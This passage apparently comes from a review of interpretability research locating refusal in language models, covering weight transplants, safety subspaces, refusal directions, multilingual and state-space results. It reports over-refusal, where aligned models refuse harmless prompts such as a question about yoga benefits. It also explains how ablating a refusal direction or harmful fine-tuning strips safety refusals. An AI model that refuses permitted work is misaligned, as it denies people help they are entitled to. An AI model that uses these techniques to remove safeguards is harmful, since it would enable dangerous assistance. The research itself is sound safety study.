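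Adding more aligned weights did not always increase refusals. On TwinPrompt, the Qwen hybrid's refusals rose from 7 with one group to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. In the Llama pair, layers 20–23 alone produced no refusals on any benchmark. Added last, they raised the count from 12 to 21 on TwinPrompt and from 12 to 17 on AdvBench, but when they were added seventh on SGXSTest, the count fell from 8 to 4.

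The same thing happened on a smaller scale inside layers 8–11. On AdvBench, the Qwen twin refused 6 prompts with the MLP block from layer 8, 5 with the one from layer 9, and 2 with both blocks. Layer 8 was the best single layer on all three benchmarks, but on TwinPrompt it produced 3 refusals by itself, and layers 8 and 10 together produced 7, as many as all four layers.

These sets were small, so Zong and colleagues repeated the main experiments for the Qwen pair with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

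| Weights copied into the twin | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP blocks | 61 | 33 |
| MLP blocks in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

The greedy search again started with layers 8–11 and peaked at 64 refusals with six of the seven groups, compared with 61 with all seven. A separate search for over-refusal added the groups in a different order and reached 23 refusals with six groups. These were not the same six, so the 64 and the 23 come from different hybrids.

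The harmless prompts were ones that the aligned model tends to refuse by mistake. The 33% therefore means that moving the MLP blocks carried over about a third of the aligned model's mistaken refusals, along with 61% of its correct ones. It is not the over-refusal rate on ordinary questions.

### Is "localised" the right word?

Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is localised, mostly in the MLP blocks and particularly around layers 8–11, and that the parts interact. Their figures support the claim that the parts interact more strongly than the claim that refusal is localised.

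The aligned model refuses all 100 harmful prompts, because that is how they were selected. The twin with aligned MLP blocks refused 61 and the twin with aligned attention refused 8. Even if no prompt appears in both groups, that makes 69, so at least

$$100 - (61 + 8) = 31$$

prompts needed more than either kind of weight alone. If the 8 were all among the 61, the number is 39. The same sum works for depth. The first half of the layers gave 24 refusals and the second half 44, so at least 32 prompts needed weights from both halves. Roughly a third of the refusals thus depended on a combination that spans the network.

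These figures are slightly too high if the aligned model would not refuse every prompt a second time. Zong and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.6, so a prompt could have passed the filter by chance. But a few such prompts would not account for 31.

The comparison between MLP blocks and attention also does not adjust for size. The MLP blocks contain about seven times as many weights as attention in the Qwen architecture, and about four times as many in the Llama architecture. A fairer comparison from the same experiment is between four layers of MLP blocks in the Qwen model, which have about 815 million weights, and the attention weights of all 28 layers, which total about 822 million. On the 100 prompts, attention gave 8 refusals. Of the seven groups of MLP blocks, the best three gave 13, 11 and 8, and the rest gave between 4 and 7. With a similar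 number of weights, attention did about as well as a typical group of MLP blocks. The total for all the MLP blocks is much higher because they contain many more weights and work together.

Layers 8–11 stand out less on this view. Their MLP blocks hold about 11% of the model's weights and restored 13% of the refusals, while an even split of the 61 refusals among seven groups would give each about 14%. These layers are in the first half of the network, but the second half restored nearly twice as many refusals as the first.

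The gap between the best group and the next best, layers 20–23, was 2 refusals in 100, which is well within chance. Zong and colleagues tested three orders of adding the groups on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Once all seven groups have been added, the three hybrids are the same model, yet that model refused 3 prompts in two of the tests and 6 in the other. Sampling alone can evidently produce a difference of 3 prompts in 30, and many of the differences between single groups and layers are no larger than that. The greedy search adds to the problem because it tries 28 hybrids in the Qwen pair, and the winners' reported scores come from the same prompts used to select them.

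Layers 8–11 came first in every search, including the one on the larger set, which chance cannot easily explain. This is evidence of some concentration in the middle of the first half of the layers, at least for these two pairs. But the model refuses only when the combined effect of the groups is large enough, and a test of single groups is poorly suited to detecting that. Suppose that each of seven groups adds 0.5 to a refusal score and the model refuses when the score is above 2. Moving any four groups or fewer gives no refusals, and adding any fifth makes the model refuse. An experimenter would find nothing in the single-group test and might credit the group moved fifth, although all seven contribute equally. The Llama pair behaves rather like this, with almost no refusals from any single group and 21 out of 30 from all eight on TwinPrompt.

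"Unevenly distributed" would describe the results better than "localised". Refusal is localised if it depends on a small, identifiable part of the model. The MLP blocks are identifiable, but they make up about three quarters of the Qwen model. Layers 8–11 are a smaller part, but most refusals did not transfer with them.

Zong and colleagues could also try the opposite transplant, putting the twin's layers 8–11 into the aligned model and counting how many refusals disappear. If nearly all of them did, those layers would be necessary for refusal, though far from sufficient, and the case for calling refusal localised would be much stronger. They would also need to use unfiltered prompts. They kept only prompts on which the two models disagree, which sharpened the contrast but left out every harmful prompt that the twin already refused. Refusing those prompts might depend on older mechanisms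 elsewhere in the network.

### Looking for a safety subspace

Refusal could be spread over many layers and still be separate from everything else the model does, if fine-tuning changed the weights in every layer along directions that serve only safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found none (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025).

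They started from the difference between each aligned model's weights and its base model's, and took the directions in which the weights had changed most. Such a set of directions is called a subspace. They then trained the aligned model further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and measured how much of the new change $\Delta$ fell within the subspace:

$$E = \frac{\lVert P\Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

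Here $P$ keeps only the part of $\Delta$ that lies in the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, training on harmful answers should give a higher $E$ than training on mathematics. The two values of $E$ were about equal, and neither was higher than the values for random subspaces of the same size.

Ponkshe and colleagues also kept only the part of each change that lay in the subspace and tested the resulting models. Keeping this part improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large part chosen at random, and after harmful training it made the models more harmful. They conclude that any training has a strong effect in these directions. The difference from random choices was not always large. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the smallest Llama model scored 3.66 when they kept the most important three quarters of the directions, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for the two kinds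 of random choice.

In the reverse test, they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the change that lay in the subspace. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced mathematical ability, and removing the part in a random subspace reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. They repeated these analyses for single layers and found none where safety was separate from general learning.

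This left open whether a safety subspace existed somewhere else. To find out, they compared the main directions of different weight changes with each other, using the measure

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top} Q_W \rVert^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

where the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are the main directions of two changes, at right angles to each other within each set, and $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if they span the same space. Two random sets of 100 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.02.

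Alignment and harmful training push a model's safety in opposite directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues expected the two to share a safety subspace if one existed. All the overlaps were above chance, but the largest was between harmful training and training on mathematics. The results were similar when they replaced the aligned models with versions trained only on safe answers, or with one that had learned safety through DPO.

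This is the broadest evidence against safety having its own separate part of the weights, though the last comparison is weaker than it looks. Harmful training could undo alignment by bypassing the directions that alignment used. Wei and colleagues suspect this happened in their frozen models, and DPO similarly bypassed the toxic neurons in GPT2-medium. A safety subspace could then exist without showing up in the overlap. The study also rated how harmful the answers were on a scale, rather than measuring whether the model refused, and it tested only linear subspaces. Refusal could still depend on a particular set of heads and MLP blocks whose weights are also used for other tasks.

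Wei and colleagues' result on ranks conflicts with these findings, at least in part. When they removed about 2.5% of the ranks, the model lost refusal but little ordinary ability, which should be impossible if the two are completely entangled. Both studies included a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so the choice of model does not explain the conflict. Their methods and measures of usefulness differ. Wei and colleagues decomposed the finished model's responses to harmful prompts and excluded whatever ordinary tasks shared, while Ponkshe and colleagues decomposed the changes made by training. Safety may also have a small separable part alongside a large shared one. That would fit the sharp loss of ordinary ability when Wei and colleagues removed the top-ranked safety weights without excluding what ordinary tasks shared.

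### The layers that different studies name

The table compares the layers that studies have linked to refusal or to recognising harm. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the model's total number of layers. Some studies count layers from 0 and others from 1, so the figures may be off by one layer.

| Study | Model | Measure | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | five model families | probe | from the first few layers onwards | from near 0% |
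| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | three 7–8B models | probe | no layer singled out | throughout |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3 8B Instruct | scaling weights, over-refusal | 6–12 of 32 | 19–38% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2 7B Chat | scaling weights, over-refusal | 6–14 of 32 | 19–44% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 2B | scaling weights, over-refusal | 6–11 of 18 | 33–61% |
| Li and colleagues | Phi-3 mini | scaling weights, over-refusal | 11–15 of 32 | 34–47% |
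| Zong and colleagues | Qwen pair | transplant | 8–11 of 28 | 29–39% |
| Zong and colleagues | Llama pair | transplant | 8–11 of 32 | 25–34% |
| García-Ferrero and colleagues | Qwen3-Next-80B | correlation with refusal | "deeper layers" | late |
| Herring and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | difference in neuron activation | last 3 of 16 | 81–94% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | patching | 29–31 of 32 | 91–97% |

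Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained probes on 100 malicious and 100 harmless prompts and found high accuracy across the layers of three models. However, the probes tended to misclassify harmless prompts as malicious when they resembled harmful ones. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, studied refusals on politically sensitive topics, which may work differently from refusals of harmful requests.

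From top to bottom, the locations in the table run from the start of the network to the end, and most of that variation comes from the measure used. A probe can succeed many layers before the model uses the information, while patching tends to identify layers close to the output whatever the behaviour. Llama models appear at 0%, 30% and 95% of the way through the network, and all three figures could be correct for the same model. They would describe where harm becomes detectable, where fine-tuning made changes that matter, and where the model settles on "I cannot".

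Li and colleagues found that the gap between malicious and normal questions appears only after alignment, whereas Zhou and colleagues could already detect harm in base models with probes. The results could differ because Li and colleagues used cosine similarity, which depends on the whole vector, while a probe can pick out one direction and ignore the others. Suppose every activation has a length of 10, and harmful and harmless prompts differ only along one axis, with values of 0.5 and −0.5. The angle between them is about 6 degrees, which ordinary differences in topic could easily hide, yet a probe could still separate them along that axis. If fine-tuning changed the values to 3 and −3, the angle would be about 35 degrees. In that case, the base model would already contain the distinction, and alignment would make it large enough to show up in cosine similarity.

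Ponkshe and colleagues found no distinct safety region in the activations either, for a similar reason. They compared the main directions of activations for mathematics problems and for two collections of harmful prompts. The directions for the two harmful collections did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics. But this measure compares the directions that account for most of the activations, and harm may account for very little, so a probe can detect harm along a direction that barely affects the measure. Ponkshe and colleagues also recorded activations at the last token of the reply, long after the decision to refuse or comply, while Zhou and colleagues recorded them at the end of the prompt.

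For Llama 3 models of 8 billion parameters, Li and colleagues named layers 6–12 by scaling weights and counting over-refusals, and Zong and colleagues named layers 8–11 by moving weights and counting refusals. This agreement in the table deserves some weight because the two methods have little in common apart from acting on weights, and the aligned models were trained differently. However, the evidence from the Llama pair for layers 8–11 on their own is only 3 refusals out of 90, so the agreement is a reason for further experiments but hardly a confirmation.

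It is also unclear whether the agreement concerns absolute or relative depth. Three of Li and colleagues' ranges start at layer 6, even though Gemma 2B has only 18 layers and the Llama models have 32. Zong and colleagues likewise found the same layers in models with 28 and 32 layers, but those depths are too close to distinguish absolute from relative depth. Testing a model with 80 layers would distinguish them.

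The results of freezing weights also conflict, and the choice of measure does not explain this conflict as easily. Li and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both froze the weights they had identified as safety-critical in Llama-2 7B Chat, then trained the model further. Li and colleagues found that freezing a few whole layers preserved much of the model's safety, but Wei and colleagues found that freezing two thirds of all weights barely helped after training on 50 or more examples. One explanation is that a frozen layer always computes the same function of its input, whereas every layer's function can still change when the frozen weights are scattered. The training data and the amount of training also differed. Even if freezing certain layers preserves safety, this would not settle where refusal is located, since Hase and colleagues showed that where a fact can be controlled can differ from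 where it is located.

The clearest real disagreement is within Zong and colleagues' own study, which used the same method on both model pairs. In the Llama pair, the first half of the layers gave 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three benchmarks, and the second half gave 0, 2 and 0. In the Qwen pair, the second half did at least as well as the first on every benchmark and clearly better on the larger set. Differences in architecture, safety data or what the twins had already learned could explain this. Two pairs are too few to tell which, and a third might well show another pattern.

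## The refusal direction in the model's activations

Experiments on weights have produced conflicting results about where refusal is located, and several suggest that much of the network contributes. Experiments on activations have found a simpler pattern, in which refusal in many aligned models depends heavily on a single direction in the residual stream. An experimenter can find this direction with a few hundred prompts. Kissane and colleagues used directions of this kind to compare base and aligned models. But every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so someone who knows the direction may still not know which attention heads or MLP blocks produce it.

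### The difference of means

To find the direction, an experimenter runs the model on a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $S$ of harmless ones, records the residual stream at one layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p)$$

Here $x(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$. Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of several thousand. Two harmful prompts give (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so their difference $r$ is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. The score of an activation along the direction is its dot product with $\hat{r}$.

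| Prompt | Activation | Score | After adding $r$ | After removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (4, 7) | 8.0 | | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Harmless 1 | (1, 3) | 3.0 | (4, 7) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Harmful 2 | (6, 5) | 7.6 | | (1.44, −1.08) |
| Harmless 2 | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (6, 5) | (1.44, −1.08) |

Adding $r$ tests sufficiency. It moves the first harmless prompt to (4, 7), exactly where the first harmful prompt is. If the model then refuses the harmless prompt, a shift along this direction is enough to cause refusal. Removing the direction tests necessity. The experimenter subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $\hat{r}$:

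$$x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Both prompts in the first pair end up at (−0.8, 0.6), and both in the second at (1.44, −1.08). The two pairs still differ, perhaps by topic, but later layers no longer have any information about which prompt in a pair was harmful. If the model now answers the harmful prompts, its refusals depended on the direction. In a real model, the prompts in a pair never match this exactly, because the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in other dimensions.

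Removal sets every score to 0, but the harmless prompts normally score about 2.8. This puts the model in a state that neither kind of prompt produces, so experimenters need to check that the model still handles ordinary tasks. The choice of prompts also matters, because $r$ includes every average difference between the two sets. If most of the harmful prompts were about chemistry, $r$ would partly be a chemistry direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers, which takes out much of what the two sets share.

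### The result in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Developers had aligned some by preference training and others by supervised fine-tuning. For each model, the researchers calculated the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. From these candidate directions, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while changing the model's other behaviour least.

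The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token position sharply reduced the refusals. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B IT was asked for three benefits of yoga and declined to list any, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of ordinary ability, but the models did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

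Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, but called their work an existence proof rather than a careful study of how to find the best direction. They also warned that the direction's meaning is unclear. They named it for its effect, but it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something that people have no simple word for. The yoga reply fits the "danger" reading quite well, since adding the direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous and therefore refuse. Other researchers have since looked for separate signals for harm and refusal.

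Removing a single direction almost ended refusal in the five models that He and colleagues tested, but not in the supervised version of Llama-3.1-8B that Du and colleagues tested, so such a direction is not equally necessary in every model. Removal also changes every layer at once, so it does not show which layer mattered. Adding the direction at only one layer shows that the layers after it can turn the signal into a refusal.

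### One direction or several?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the claim that a single direction controls refusal. They used gradient descent to find directions, rather than averaging activations, and adjusted a random vector until it met three requirements: adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts, removing it stopped refusals of harmful ones, and removing it left the answers to harmless prompts unchanged. The resulting directions had fewer side effects than the difference of means. Gemma 2 9B normally scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA, compared with 52.8 after the difference-of-means direction was removed and 56.7 after the optimised one was removed. Some of what the difference of means captures is therefore not needed for refusal.

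They then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Such a region is a cone, made up of all combinations of some perpendicular vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ with weights that are not negative:

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \text{not all } 0\}$$

They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions increased, a larger share of the directions sampled from the cone had only a weak effect. The effect weakened more slowly in larger Qwen models, possibly because their wider residual streams have room for more distinct directions.

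A cone of directions can come from a single mechanism. Suppose that, in the two-dimensional example, a later component adds the two coordinates and the model refuses when the sum is above 8. Both harmful prompts have a sum of 11 and both harmless ones a sum of 4. Removing the direction (1, 0) lowers the harmful sums to 7 and 5, so the model stops refusing. Adding 5 units of it raises the harmless sums to 9, so the model refuses. The direction (0, 1) also passes both tests, as does every direction between the two. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though the sum is the model's only refusal signal.

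Wollschläger and colleagues recognised that perpendicular directions may still affect each other. When they removed a direction perpendicular to the difference of means, activations in later layers also pointed less strongly along the difference of means, and removing the difference of means had the same effect on the perpendicular direction. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They searched for directions close to this standard and found several that affected refusal more than random directions did, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as they removed more of these directions together, and with four removed it exceeded the effect of removing the difference of means. Removing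 several difference-of-means vectors from different layers gave no such gain.

Their results support several distinct signals but don't establish their conclusion that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, because signals that don't affect each other can still feed the same later component. In the example, removing (1, 0) leaves the second coordinate unchanged, yet both coordinates go into one sum. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) similarly reports that different ways of steering refusal in real models act through a shared circuit.

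The method also limits what we can conclude from the cones. The researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated with the difference-of-means direction, and they say this may have hidden more distinct mechanisms. This kind of search also finds vectors that can control refusal, whether or not the model relies on them with ordinary prompts. Changing a prompt's text could lower the activity along one of the new directions, but the researchers had searched for text that would do this.

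In at least one model, one direction affects refusal much more than the others. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) ranked five directions in Qwen 3 8B and added each to harmless prompts. The first reliably caused refusals. The second caused some but soon made the output nonsensical, the third and fourth changed little, and the fifth caused no refusals. Removing the lower-ranked directions without the first was also much less effective. The paper does not rule out a mistake in its implementation.

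A low cosine similarity between two refusal directions is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that, to a linear approximation, an experimenter who sees only outputs cannot single out one steering vector. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes to an activation affect the output scores. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then

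$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. If the later layers in the example used only the second coordinate, (3, 4) and (−3, 4) would be equally good refusal directions, although the angle between them is about 74 degrees.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, but not for refusal. In one case, two sentiment vectors that pointed in very different directions (cosine similarity −0.54) had about the same effect. That could easily happen because neither vector has much effect, so the mathematical argument is more convincing than this result.

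Two refusal directions can also have the same effect on behaviour but different effects on the model's activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.25 whose effects on behaviour were indistinguishable. One moved the activations towards the pattern seen in ordinary refusals, while the other produced a pattern dominated by features for the opening words of a refusal.

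### Refusing for different reasons

Models also decline requests that are not harmful, for example because the question is incomplete or asks for something a language model cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 11 kinds included refusals of several types of harmful request, of incomplete questions, of questions that treat the model as a person, and of harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarity between two of the directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the other directions.

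Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions had the same effect on how often a model refused. The test set had 200 prompts, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With any one of the directions added, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the replies. A direction from questions that treat the model as a person led to replies about not being human, and one from incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared control knob for refusal.

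The directions had similar effects partly because the steering was so strong. When a model refuses nearly everything, the effects can't differ much. Weaker steering produced the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, although the directions for non-safety refusals took effect more gradually. Even at full strength, there were exceptions to this similarity. With the direction for incomplete questions, Qwen-7B-Chat refused 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones, about the same as without steering.

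Removing directions revealed larger differences. Without the safety direction, the models no longer made most of their safety refusals but still refused about 30–50% of prompts in the non-safety categories, so these refusals must also depend on something else. A direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal was much more general. On a test set that combined the categories, removing it ended 87% of refusals in the Qwen model, 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama-3-8B.

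On the same combined set, removing the main safety direction stopped only 2% of Gemma's refusals and 14% of Llama's. These results are hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals that Joad and colleagues describe, and with studies of other prompt sets in which removing one safety direction stops nearly all refusals in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts per class for each direction, a quarter of the number in the original study, so their single-category directions may be less accurate. The low figures may therefore be due as much to inaccurate estimates as to the models themselves.

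A more controlled test supports the change in wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* used questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, which Gemma-2-9B-IT already refused. Adding the harm direction left the decision to refuse mostly unchanged, but words and phrases such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.1 and 2.2. The reverse experiment, which added the self-reference direction to harmful prompts, had a much smaller effect. Each test used only ten prompts, but with the harm direction added, all ten responses used this vocabulary more often than the original average.

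*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also found that refusal has a more complex structure in general contexts than in safety contexts, where one direction is enough to suppress it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that accounting for 80% of the variance in activations takes more dimensions for mistakenly refused prompts than for refused harmful prompts. But variance can come from topic as well as refusal, so this result does not show that over-refusal has a more complicated cause.

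In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare refusals a model should give because it has no answer, as with a question about an invented person, with those it should give because the answer could do harm, as with a request for a private individual's details. They built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and form. Each set has one prompt for each kind of refusal and, for each of these, a close variant that the model should answer. They subtracted the model's activations on the answerable variants from its activations on the refused prompts, which removes much of the influence of topic and wording. They did this in three released models and in versions of the same models that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

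At the layer where they agreed most, the knowledge and safety directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. This is clearly higher than the typical values among the 11 kinds, which suggests that part of the difference between those 11 directions came from the subjects of the prompts. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along the line midway between the two and a remainder. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These numbers add no new evidence, because for two unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$ they are always

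$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

Even perpendicular directions would have a "shared" part of 0.71.

The probe results were less symmetrical. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal. The knowledge probe may instead have learned to recognise invented names, which would not help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

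They also found that the direction specific to knowledge refusals separated the two kinds only in the last few layers. They call the process "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. The second step fits the evidence on wording, but the first needs some care because a model has to detect either harm or missing knowledge before it has a reason to refuse. The late signal may reflect how the model explains its refusal more than why it refuses.

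### Other languages and other architectures

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance with harmful prompts in all of them. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, with compliance close to or above 90% in most languages for each of three models. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel.

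The models separated harmful prompts from harmless ones better in some languages than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a measure of how cleanly the two groups cluster was 0.50 in English but 0.22 in German, although the difference was slight in Gemma 2 9B. A model can have the same refusal direction in two languages and still refuse less reliably in one, because harmful prompts in that language don't move the activations as far along that direction.

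Yoruba was the exception among the 14 languages. The models complied with 57–83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba before any intervention, and adding a refusal direction only partly lowered that rate. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated the experiments in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any intervention, the model complied with 5% of harmful prompts in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

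The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one. Removing it raised compliance with English prompts to 93%. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not work, even in their own languages. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance with Bashkir prompts to 72%. The likely cause, also suggested for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, is that when a model refuses few harmful prompts, the difference of means may mostly reflect what the prompts are about.

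Adding the English refusal direction to the model's activations reduced compliance from 88% to 41% on Bashkir prompts and from 92% to 43% on Tajik prompts. The later layers can evidently turn this signal into a refusal in both languages, though not every time. Harmful prompts in Bashkir and Tajik seem to produce too little of the signal. If so, the weakness is mainly in the components that write the signal rather than in those that read it. A refusal rate alone could not have shown where the weakness is.

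A model doesn't need attention to have a refusal direction. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary updated at every token instead of using attention. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba on the same prompts, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets, and used it to map Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba's activations. Removing the mapped direction raised the share of harmful prompts that Falcon-Mamba answered unsafely from 10.5% to 44.0%. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction raised it to 41.5%, while removing a random direction left it at 9.0%.

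Results were mixed in two other models without a standard transformer design. In RWKV-6, a recurrent model, removing the transferred direction raised unsafe answers from 3% to 55%, but removing a random direction also raised them to 32%. In Zamba2, which combines attention with state-space layers, removing the transferred direction at the state-space layers raised unsafe answers from 9% to 93%, while removing it at the attention layers raised them only to 17%.

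Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a rotation cannot create a refusal direction that isn't there, so the two models must share one. But they fitted the rotation to harmful and harmless prompts, and the contrast between the two groups is probably one of the largest differences in the data. If so, the best rotation would line up the two refusal directions almost automatically. As a check, they held out whole categories of harm from a probe transferred in the same way. On the hardest category, this probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe lost accuracy together, which is some evidence of a deeper similarity. At the very least, the experiment shows that a very different architecture can also have a direction that affects refusal.

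### What a direction leaves open

The residual stream is a sum, so the score along the refusal direction is also a sum. On entering layer $l$, it is

$$\hat{r}\cdot x^{(l)} = \hat{r}\cdot x^{(1)} + \sum_{c} \hat{r}\cdot o_c$$

where $x^{(1)}$ is the starting vector and $o_c$ is what each earlier attention head or MLP block $c$ has added. The first harmful prompt in the example has a score of 8 and its harmless partner a score of 3. One attention head could supply the difference of 5 by itself, or 50 components could each supply 0.1. The difference of means is the same in both cases, and removing the direction sets the score to 0 in both. Someone who wants to know which components write the signal has to measure their contributions separately. Arditi and colleagues began to do this in one small model, where they examined the eight attention heads that contributed most.

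It is equally unclear which components read the direction. A vector added at layer 10 stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it, so an MLP block in layer 11 and a head in layer 25 could both respond to it. If adding the direction at layer 10 causes refusals, at least one component that uses it comes at or after that layer. If harmful and harmless prompts already differ along the direction at layer 10, at least one component before that layer has written to it. These results narrow the possible locations but leave most of the network as candidates.

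Bosco and Srinivasan provide a clear case in which the place of the intervention says nothing about the place of the mechanism. They calculated a refusal direction from what a layer of Falcon-Mamba newly adds to the residual stream. Then they added this direction either to the layer's output or to the residual stream itself, on harmful prompts disguised to get past the model's refusals. Unsafe answers fell to 6% both times. The architecture makes this almost inevitable, because the layer's output goes into the residual stream anyway:

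$$x + (y + \alpha\hat{r}) = (x + y) + \alpha\hat{r}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream before the layer, $y$ is the layer's output and $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering. The effect of steering depended on where the direction was calculated. At the same strength, a direction calculated from the accumulated residual stream mostly broke the text down into repetition. One internal quantity of Falcon-Mamba, which sets how much each token changes the running summary, separated harmful from harmless prompts very well but did not control refusal, since forcing it to a constant value left refusal unchanged.

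The direction also does not explain why a prompt scores highly. In the earlier example with two signals, one network relied on harmful meaning and the other on alarming wording, and both refused the same training prompts. If both networks write their refusal score to the same direction, the difference of means on those prompts is identical, and so are the effects of adding and removing the direction.

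## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse as separate steps

Suppose a website asks a language model to label each user's post as safe or dangerous. If a post contains instructions for making a weapon, the model should label it "dangerous", so it has to recognise the harm without refusing the task. If a single signal represented both harm and refusal, recognising the harm would also push the model to refuse.

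In the earlier example with three components, A and B detected harm and C was a gate that multiplied their sum by 1. If C were 0 for labelling tasks and 1 for ordinary requests, the model could detect harm in both cases but refuse only the ordinary requests. The question of where refusal is located would then be ambiguous, because it could refer to A and B, which recognise harm, or to C, which determines whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues left open whether their refusal direction represents recognising harm or deciding to refuse.

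### Two positions and two directions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat template that follows it. They had noticed that chat models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens after the instruction, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

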